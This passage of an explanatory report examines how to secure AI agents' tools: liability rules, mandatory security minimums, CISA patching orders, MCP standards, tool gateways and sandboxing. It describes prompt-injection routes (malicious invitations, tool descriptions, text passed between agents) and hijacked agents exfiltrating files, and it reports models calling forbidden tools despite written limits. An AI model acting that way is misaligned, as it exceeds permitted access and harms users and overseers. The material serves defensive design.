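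v₁·P(x₁) − v₂·(1 − P(x₁)) − c₁·x₁

and one more unit of effort changes this by (v₁ + v₂)·P′(x₁) − c₁. Early units of effort add more than later ones, so P′(x₁) is larger than P′(x*), and the change is larger than (c₁ + c₂) − c₁ = c₂. That is positive, so party 1 keeps adding effort until it reaches x*. The same argument applies to party 2.

For the three authors, due care is ln(30/8) = 1.32, which raises reliability from 0.50 to 0.73. A volunteer who kept care at 0.69 would have to pay the others 20 half the time and would end up with −8.47. The volunteer therefore complies and is left with 0.72, less than half of the 1.53 they had before.

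The regulator could get the same effort by fining the volunteer instead of the company. At 8.75 per failure, the volunteer would choose an effort of exactly 1.32. But the system would still fail 27% of the time, and the volunteer would owe the fine each time despite having done everything the regulator wanted. The volunteer's expected payoff would be −1.61, so they would do better to withdraw the tool. The negligence rule avoids this because those who comply pay nothing.

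Worse equilibria can survive under the negligence rule, as Varian notes, though the legal standard gives everyone an obvious level to aim for. Whether they survive may depend on how courts treat causation. If the other two authors do nothing, the system is certain to fail. The volunteer would then find it worth spending 6.61 to comply if a court would otherwise charge them 20 for being careless, but would lose that incentive if the court excused them because the system would have failed anyway.

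The negligence rule also produces the best result under total effort and any other aggregation rule. This is useful for agents, whose tools probably follow a mixture of aggregation rules. However, the court needs to know everyone's costs and benefits to set the right level of care, and it would have to guess them for tools whose authors have never met.

### A simulated minimum

Instead of relying on lawsuits, a regulator could require a minimum amount of spending on security. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) simulated this for ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's data and demand payment, in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*. Their model has 5,000 defenders, 50 attackers and 200 insurers. They based the defenders' wealth on the world's 1,000 largest companies and gave attackers a thousandth as much on average.

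In each round, a defender can invest in security, buy insurance or do neither, choosing whichever has the lowest expected loss. Each attacker then draws 100 random targets and attacks those it expects to profit from, if it can afford to. A defender's "posture" is its chance of stopping an attack. The average posture starts at 28%. Hastings and Sethumadhavan match this to spending 1% of resources a year on security, which is roughly the real-world average.

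| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| No requirement | Defenders lose everything, mostly to ransoms and recovery costs |
| Spend at least 1% per round | Defenders lose everything, mostly to security spending |
| Spend at least 2% per round | Attacks stop, and defenders keep a sizeable part of their wealth |
| Spend at least 3%, 4% or 5% per round | Attacks stop, but defenders overspend |
| Compulsory insurance | Defenders lose everything, and insurers gain about 10% |
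| Insurance sold without profit | Defenders lose everything, and insurers lose about 10% |

Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that security is a weakest-link game, without building that into their model. Attackers first rob weak defenders, then use the money to attack strong ones. The harm spreads more slowly than a flood on Hirshleifer's island, but a strong defender's own spending still can't make up for its neighbours' neglect. Insurance changes little because it redistributes losses without making attacks less profitable.

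The formulas in the paper help explain why 2% works when 1% doesn't. An attack is profitable on average only while posture is below about 54%. Some of each year's spending, such as on equipment, keeps part of its value, so steady spending of 2% produces a posture of 71%, while 1% produces 40%. But the paper also gives a posture of only 28% for steady spending of 1%. If that figure is right, 2% would produce 52%, and attacks would still be slightly profitable. The existence of a threshold therefore seems more reliable than its exact position.

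The final wealth figures need even more caution, because much of the difference between them could come from how long the runs last. Defenders earn nothing in the main version of the model, so compulsory spending alone eventually ruins them. The simulation stops after 50 rounds without an attack, and the 2% runs end soon after round 50. At that point, defenders who paid only the minimum would have 36% of their wealth left (0.98^50). The 1% runs last about 700 rounds, after which the same defenders would have less than 0.1% left.

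When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let defenders' wealth grow by 1% or more per round, it outgrew the ransoms even though posture fell to zero. They declined to draw strong conclusions from that version and don't claim the model is realistic. The model also leaves out attacks that spread from one organisation to another, which is the main concern with an agent's tools.

### The US patching order

Evidence on compulsory minimums comes from CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a November 2021 order that gave civilian federal agencies deadlines for fixing every flaw in CISA's catalogue of known-exploited flaws. *BOD 22-01* says attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws, so agencies should fix those first. Agencies had to report their progress, but the order didn't penalize those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek.

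Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley of CISA report in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies. The share fell by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but didn't have to follow the order. If both groups had started at 20%, agencies would have ended at 5.6% and the others at 13.8%. The order probably accounts for some of the gap, though the groups may have differed in other ways.

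The same staff reported that listed flaws took nine fewer days to fix than unlisted ones, or 36 fewer if they were on internet-facing systems. This is weaker evidence of the order's effect, because organisations outside the government also fix listed flaws faster. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used internet scans by the security company Bitsight and found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others. Listed flaws also tend to be more severe, and among medium-severity flaws, listed and unlisted ones took almost the same time to fix.

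Edwards also found that agencies were 63% more likely than everyone else to fix a listed flaw by its deadline, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% in time and others fixed 34.2%. The scans covered only internet-facing systems and about a fifth of the catalogue, and the comparison doesn't show how agencies performed before the order.

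An improvement of that size is worth having, but it would do little to stop an attacker who needs only one flaw. If an agency had five such flaws and an independent 53.6% chance of fixing each in time, it would have only a 4% chance of fixing all five in time. With a 34.2% chance per flaw, that would fall to 0.5%.

The only direct before-and-after figure for patching times concerns an earlier order. In FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*, Chris Krebs, then head of CISA, credited one of the first directives with cutting the average time to patch critical flaws from 149 days to 20. He probably meant the 2015 order, which gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws that government scans had found. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that over four years agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws (69%) on time. The department that issued the order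 checked the fixes itself, so these figures don't rely on the agencies' own reports.

In June 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 order with one that sorts flaws by risk. CISA (2026) lists four criteria: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it could do. Agencies have three days to fix, disable or take offline any system with the most serious flaws, according to Satter (2026). The least serious flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted whether more than a hundred agencies could meet the deadline, CyberScoop reported.

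### Standards that apply to agents' tools

Agents' tools already face several standards, but most set a low minimum or bind somebody other than the tool's author.

The MCP specification makes authorization optional, so a server author can leave a server open to everyone. Server authors who offer authorization should follow the specification's rules, but nobody inspects servers for compliance. Hosts can refuse to connect to an open server, but they don't have to.

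Directories and registries can set conditions for a listing. The official MCP Registry checks that publishers control the name they publish under, but it sets no minimum for the security of their code. Anthropic's 2025 policy for its own directory went further by requiring authors to label tools as read-only or destructive, and to use OAuth if their service needed a login. Anthropic can refuse or remove a listing, so it can enforce the policy without a court. But an author who doesn't want a listing can ignore the policy, and users can still connect an unlisted server.

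Microsoft Foundry lets customers make guardrails compulsory. According to Microsoft, an owner or policy manager can require minimum controls, such as content filters, for every model deployment in a subscription. Automatic scans then flag deployments that don't meet the requirements. The owner can exempt test environments and older deployments that can't meet them.

These policies solve the coordination problem inside one company, because one person sets the level for every team. But they apply to model deployments, and an agent's own guardrail settings override its model's, so a deployment could pass the scan while an agent that uses it has weaker checks. The policies also don't require outside authors to secure their MCP servers.

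The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of products with digital elements. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) explains that since 11 September 2026 they have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reporting rule includes products already on the market. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also have a process for handling flaws. The calendar company may well have to comply, but the volunteer probably doesn't, because the Act exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

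The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in the United States in early December 2026, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

If this clause would make developers liable however careful they had been, it would be closer to strict liability than to a negligence rule. That could work well where training the model to resist prompt injection adds to everyone else's efforts, since the developer can probably do this more cheaply than anyone else. It would work less well where the harm depends on the volunteer's code, which the developer can't fix. Liability could still help if the developer also runs the host, because it would give the developer a reason to isolate the timetable server or refuse to connect it when the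 volunteer won't secure it.

| Standard | Who must act | Level set | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP specification, authorization | Server authors who choose to offer it | Technical rules, but no duty to require a login | Nobody |
| Official MCP Registry | Publishers | Control of the published name | The registry |
| Anthropic's directory (2025 policy) | Authors who want a listing | Tool labels, and OAuth where a login is needed | Anthropic |
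| Foundry guardrail policies | Teams that deploy models | Minimum controls chosen by the customer | Automatic scans |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Reports of exploited flaws now, a handling process from December 2027 | National authorities |
| SAFE AI Act draft | AI developers | Liability for unintended actions against third parties | Courts, presumably, after harm occurs |

These standards barely apply to the five-tool agent's train timetable tool. Its author, whose effort matters most in the weakest-link model, has to prove control of a name to publish the tool in the registry, and probably nothing more.

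Buyers could hold tool authors to a standard where no law does. The new US patching order doesn't apply to contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with those that support or run their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory from 7 December. A company that deploys agents could write a minimum standard into its contract with the calendar company. It has no contract with the volunteer, so it can only disconnect the volunteer's tool or require that all calls to it go through a gateway.

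### The burden on small authors

A minimum standard places the greatest burden on the authors least able to meet it. In the three-author example, the volunteer breaks even at an effort of about 1.59, where reliability is 0.80. That is only a fifth above the optimal standard, so a court that set due care slightly too high would drive the volunteer out.

The company and the start-up might welcome this. If the volunteer left and there were no standard, their best equilibrium would be an effort of 1.61, with payoffs of 6.39 and 4.78, compared with 6.01 and 4.69 with the volunteer and the optimal standard. Larger vendors could therefore have a reason to lobby for strict rules that has little to do with the public interest, particularly if they sell competing tools.

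Even an optimal standard can drive out an author. When the student with a unit cost of 8 joins, the optimal effort for all four is 0.92. Meeting it would leave the student with a payoff of −1.33, so the student would do better to withdraw the tool. This may be the right outcome if the tool is worth little, but a standard alone could also drive out a valuable tool that its author gives away.

Lowering the cost of compliance avoids much of the problem. If a free testing kit halved the volunteer's unit cost, the volunteer would have 4.03 left after meeting the original standard of 1.32, far more than without a standard. The company could pay for the kit out of its own gain. The kit would be more useful than a certificate that costs a volunteer as much as it costs a large company.

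A regulator or directory could also ask less of tools that can do little damage, as the new US order does for low-risk flaws. For agents, sensible criteria would include whether a tool takes in text from outsiders and whether it can change or send anything. Tool developers would then have an incentive to understate what their tools can do, so someone else would need to check those descriptions.

### Box-ticking

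Standards can also lead people to improve their records instead of their security. Sistany argues that well-kept records are cheaper than fixes and easier for an outsider to inspect. A company can carefully document why it postponed a repair and still ship the flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act's duties on handling flaws will require manufacturers to have a procedure, but won't require them to fix any particular flaw before a release.

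Targets based on percentages are especially easy to game. Suppose a vendor finds 100 flaws and reports fixing 60% of them. If it turns off a scanner that found 30 of the unfixed flaws, it can report fixing 60 out of 70, or 86%, without changing the software. Guardrail coverage can be gamed in the same way. The example vendor's classifier covers 20% of the grid for five tools, but it would cover 50% if the vendor left email, the calendar and the timetable off its list. Sistany would make companies publish what they scanned alongside the percentage, which would at least make such a change visible.

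A duty to act on known flaws can discourage people from looking for them. This may be why the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty begins with an attack, which outsiders can observe, rather than when the vendor discovers the flaw. A vendor might still fix flaws early to avoid the 24-hour report, but Sistany points out that the vendor would start with the flaws outsiders are most likely to find, which may not be the most dangerous.

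The new US order avoids this problem because an agency's deadline can start when the agency records a flaw on its own systems, even if the flaw isn't yet in CISA's catalogue. CISA can enforce this because it already receives the agencies' scan data through a shared dashboard, so it could notice if an agency stopped scanning. However, many agencies had blocked the addresses CISA uses for its external scans, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), and the new order tells agencies to unblock those addresses immediately.

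Nobody has a comparable view of agents' tools. The official registry doesn't record tool definitions, and scanners flag different servers as risky. A rule that required authors to "secure" their servers would therefore mostly produce claims that nobody could check. Compliance with narrower rules would be harder to fake. For example, a directory can test whether a server requires a login or whether its tools have changed since the last review. Such rules would miss subtler flaws, but a volunteer could follow them with little effort and an outsider could check compliance.

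## Routing every tool through one checkpoint

Minimum standards require each tool's author to do more work. A company that deploys an agent can instead route every tool through one checkpoint of its own, so authors such as the volunteer who wrote the train timetable tool have no extra work to do.

### A tool call through a gateway

A tool gateway is a program between the host and the tools. The host connects only to the gateway, and the gateway connects to the calendar company's server, the volunteer's server and all the other tool servers.

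Before the model requests any tool, the host requests a list of available tools, and the gateway returns only those on the company's list of allowed tools. The gateway can also inspect the tools' descriptions, which none of the four vendors' content checks do. In *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, Posta describes how the open-source gateway agentgateway lets a separate policy program remove a tool from the returned list before the list reaches the model.

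When the model requests a tool, the gateway identifies the agent or user making the call. It can store the login for a tool, such as a calendar, and attach it to the request, so the agent never has the password. Then it checks the call against the company's rules. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, gives the example of a user who is allowed to read a calendar note. The agent reads outside text containing an instruction to forward a secret to an attacker, and the user carelessly approves. A gateway that treats permission and approval separately still blocks the call, because the user never had permission to send anything to that address.

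The calendar's response also passes through the gateway, which can block it or remove personal data before the model reads it. Finally, the gateway logs the call. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a free set of programs for controlling agents, logs what an agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded, according to the toolkit's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*.

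A company could instead tell the model which tools it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested this with 200 tasks designed to make a forbidden tool the most relevant one. Even with a written list of permitted tools, the models chose a forbidden tool 4% (Llama 3.1 8B), 11.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 37% (Qwen 2.5 7B) of the time. With a gateway that hid the forbidden tools and refused calls to them, the rate was zero by design. These are small, older models, and the test forced them to call a tool, so a current model that could decline to call one would probably do better.

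### When a gateway is cheaper

Suppose a separate check costs 12 per tool, while a gateway costs 100 plus 2 per tool. For n tools, the costs are equal when 12n = 100 + 2n, so n = 10.

| Tools | Separate checks | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 110 |
| 10 | 120 | 120 |
| 20 | 240 | 140 |
| 50 | 600 | 200 |

The cost of covering one more tool also falls from 12 to 2, which can change how much a company protects. Suppose an agent has 20 tools, an attacker can choose any of them, and a successful attack costs the company 200. Assume both kinds of check work perfectly. Separate checks on all 20 tools would cost 240, more than the attack, so the company should buy none. A gateway for all 20 would cost 140, so the company should buy it and would then be completely protected.

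Routing only 19 of the 20 tools through the gateway would cost 138 and prevent nothing, because the attacker would use the twentieth. The company would lose 338, compared with 200 if it had bought no protection. If the twentieth tool can't go through the gateway, a separate check costing 12 would bring the spending to 150, which is still worthwhile.

For ordinary mistakes, routing only some tools through the gateway still helps, and the gateway's checks can be somewhat weaker than separate ones. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 1,000 calls a month, the vendor spent $150 on guards for its own three tools and prevented $828 of damage. A gateway that costs $100 a month plus $2 per tool would cover all five tools for $110. It would be the better choice if it prevented at least 79% of mistakes, compared with 90% for the separate guards.

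### Isolating the whole agent

A company can also run the entire agent inside a boundary. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, but Anthropic describes several wider options. Anthropic's sandbox runtime applies the same operating system limits to the whole program. A container gives the program its own files and network rules, and a virtual machine gives the agent a separate operating system.

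The steps are similar for each. The company decides which folders the agent can read or change and which internet addresses it can contact, then starts the host, file tools, hooks and local MCP servers inside the boundary. It should also keep valuable credentials outside it. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, for example, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and gives the agent only a limited credential.

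File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any sensitive file it can read, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

For the five-tool agent, isolation would stop the volunteer's timetable server from reading the user's other files. It would protect less against the calendar company's remote server, because the boundary doesn't examine the invitations that server returns. Isolation mainly limits what a hijacked agent can do, and does little to prevent the hijacking. An isolated agent can still damage any project files it has permission to change. Anthropic also advises blocking changes to Claude Code's configuration files, because those changes could affect later sessions outside the boundary.

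Isolating fifty local tools takes about the same effort as isolating five, because one boundary can contain them all. Making everyone use that boundary is harder. Claude Code can enforce its built-in sandbox, but a company that wants all its staff to use containers needs device management software to stop them from running Claude Code outside one. Anthropic's guide compares these options by what they isolate but doesn't give figures for how many attacks each one stops.

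### Tools that stay outside

A gateway covers only the calls routed through it. A tool on the model provider's servers, such as OpenAI's hosted web search, can run without its calls reaching the company's gateway. Local programs, such as shell commands, can also contact web services directly unless a network limit forces their traffic through the gateway, which is a good reason to combine a gateway with isolation.

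Users also add their own tools. GitHub lets organisations choose between "Allow all", under which developers can use any MCP server, and "Registry only", which restricts them to servers in a chosen registry. According to Microsoft's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists*, "Registry only" applies even to local servers, whose identifiers must match the registry exactly. But a matching identifier doesn't prove that a server still does what it did when somebody approved it, as Kraishan's findings on silent changes show.

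Microsoft Foundry's gateway routes only new MCP tools that a customer creates in Foundry's portal and that don't use managed OAuth login, according to Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)*. Older tools keep contacting their servers directly until somebody re-creates them. The gateway doesn't support SharePoint, OpenAPI tools or MCP tools that developers add in code. Of the example agent's five tools, it could cover the calendar connector and, if the volunteer's server had a web address, the train timetable.

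Foundry's content checks, by contrast, supported OpenAPI tools but not MCP servers as of April 2026. Depending on how a company connected the calendar, it could put it behind the content checks or the gateway, but not both. Microsoft may have closed this gap since.

### New costs

A gateway is a single point of failure, but it may make it less likely that an attacker finds a broken check. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of being broken at a given moment. With 20 separate checks that fail independently, the chance that at least one is broken is 18%, and an attacker may need only one. With a gateway, the chance is 1%, but if it breaks, all 20 tools are unprotected at once, so one attack could do far more damage.

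The company must also decide what happens when a check can't run. Posta explains that agentgateway rejects the call by default, but customers can choose to let it through. If the check can run 99.9% of the time, rejecting calls leaves the agent without tools for about 43 minutes a month, while letting them through leaves every tool unguarded for that time.

Setup mistakes affect every tool too. If nobody loads rules into Microsoft's toolkit, it allows every action by default, and its dashboard can still show the agent as "governed".

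A gateway that only applies rules seems to add little delay. Uppala's gateway took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to filter the list of tools, though on a single machine with no real network. Microsoft puts the time to evaluate a rule at under 0.1 milliseconds, and the total delay at 5 to 50 milliseconds when agents on different machines send each other messages. Classifiers take longer, but a model often needs seconds to respond anyway.

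A more serious problem is that a general check has little information about what each tool's data means. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, would let an agent read a customer list and post it to a public Slack channel if the rules allow each action. But a gateway handles both calls, so it could in principle catch a dangerous combination that separate checks would miss.

In Liu's tests, limiting what an agent could do after it had read sensitive data stopped leaks only by also blocking unrelated work. Giving the agent a reference to the data instead of the data itself worked better. The agent could pass the reference to approved destinations without reading the data.

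### What the tests found

Liu compared a gateway with a more centralized program that applied the same rules. Both blocked all 18 scripted violations and let all 25 legitimate jobs finish. In 24 other tasks with a live model, attackers reached four of their goals without these controls, while both designs blocked every call the attackers wanted. Good rules therefore seem to matter more than where they run. But Liu built both designs and assumed that the host was trustworthy. In the live tasks, strict permissions could also block harmless variations on a legitimate request.

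*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison of existing products. The university researchers tested seven gateways in their default settings. Four show the agent every tool at once, and the other three make it look up the tools it needs. The table gives the averages with GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes.

| Measure | Gateways that show every tool | Gateways with tool lookup |
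|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| The same, with 1,500 irrelevant tools added | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| Successful attacks through tools or their data | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| Time per task | 20.8 seconds | 30.1 seconds |
| The same, with 1,500 irrelevant tools added | 64.1 seconds | 38.7 seconds |
| Tokens per turn, with 1,500 irrelevant tools added | 233,300 | 12,600 |

Malicious tools accounted for almost all of the difference in attacks, and an agent with a lookup function had fewer chances to read them. Attacks that placed malicious text in tool output succeeded about equally often against both types of agent.

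Attacks still succeeded almost a third of the time with the better type, so routing every call through one gateway gives little protection unless the gateway also has good checks. Zheng and colleagues didn't test agents without a gateway, so their results can't show how much protection a gateway adds. They also ran each test only once.

Low attack success rates can be misleading as well. With the older GPT-5.1, attacks through one of the lookup gateways succeeded only 11.3% of the time. But the agent completed 23.3% of its ordinary tasks, so it was probably failing at the attackers' tasks for the same reason.

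### Shared standards and who pays for them

A company that uses several agent frameworks (kits for building agents) may have to rewrite its rules for each one. With 10 rules and 4 frameworks, it would have 40 versions to maintain. If every framework could read a common format, the company would need only 10 rules and 4 adapters, and others might already have written the adapters.

Microsoft published such a format, the Agent Control Specification, in June 2026. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) compares the specification to MCP. A policy file lists the rules that apply at up to eight points: the start and end of a session, the user's input, the final output, and before and after each model response and tool call. At each point, the host sends a snapshot of what the agent is doing and gets back an instruction to allow the action, allow it with a warning,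 deny it, ask a person or change the content.

In an example from Microsoft, an email agent must not write to anyone outside the company. A single policy file specifies the email tool and the rule, and hosts in two programming languages use it to block the same message. Posta notes that a gateway can handle the four checks around model responses and tool calls, while the other four can run inside the agent. The check before a model response can include tool descriptions, so the format can also cover the listing step.

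Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* only supplies decisions, which the host must enforce. It also stores nothing between checks, so a rule about an earlier call works only if the host includes that call in the snapshot. A host that never requests a decision about its shell still has the same gap. Chris McHenry of Aviatrix, which tested the specification, was right to call a shared standard "only as strong as the layer that enforces it", although his company sells such a layer.

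The specification is still in public preview and may change. It also has a rival with the same initials, the Agent Control Standard, according to 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*. If frameworks split between the two, companies would lose part of the saving.

The example of the company, the start-up and the volunteer shows why a shared layer can be hard to fund. Suppose the company's checks at a gateway could fully replace the other two authors' work. The company would then do all the work, as under total effort, and reliability would rise to 0.90. Before the cost of the gateway, the company would gain 2.39 and the other two would gain 12.85 between them. If the gateway cost 5, the company wouldn't build it alone, even though the three authors' combined gain of 15.24 would exceed that cost.

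Companies give away much of the shared code. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October that Alibaba had contributed OpenSandbox, a platform for isolating agents. The foundation already hosted agentgateway. Microsoft released its specification under a licence that lets anyone use it free.

Companies can earn money from related services. Microsoft makes the first 100,000 calls through a new Foundry gateway free, and 100 agents each making 1,000 calls a month would use those up in a month. InfoQ's *Azure API Management Adds Dedicated AI Gateway Tier* (2026) reported that Microsoft also released a preview in August of a separate gateway for models, MCP servers and tools. The company that deploys the agents pays to run the gateway, and it has good reason to, because the gateway mostly protects that company's agents.

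### Connecting fewer tools

A company can avoid many of these costs by connecting fewer tools. Going from five MCP servers to two roughly halves the chance of a dangerous pair, by Yosef's figures. In the three-author example, disconnecting the volunteer's tool raises the company's payoff by 2.08. If the company chooses the agent's tools, it should keep the volunteer's tool only if it values that tool at more than 2.08.

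Removing tools that nobody uses doesn't make an agent less useful and may improve its performance. With GPT-5.1, adding 1,500 irrelevant tools to gateways that show every tool cut task success from 75.3% to 65.3%. The drop was smaller with GPT-5.4, and Zheng and colleagues, who separately tested up to 358 irrelevant tools, found little change for two of three gateways. Removing a few tools from an agent with 20 would probably improve its safety more than its performance.

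Removing a tool that people need can cause problems beyond the lost feature. Uppala hid all but the permitted tools from each model, then gave it 100 requests that those tools couldn't satisfy. Llama called a permitted tool anyway 71% of the time, Qwen 14% and Haiku 1%. Users might also connect the missing tool to a personal agent that the company can't monitor.

Another option is to divide the tools between agents. One agent could have the calendar and the train timetable, and another could have email and the shell. The first could then read a malicious invitation without being able to send anything. But if a user wants to email everyone in a meeting, the first agent has to pass text from the calendar to the second, and that text could contain a prompt injection. Uppala's gateway doesn't protect against one agent handing work to another with broader permissions.
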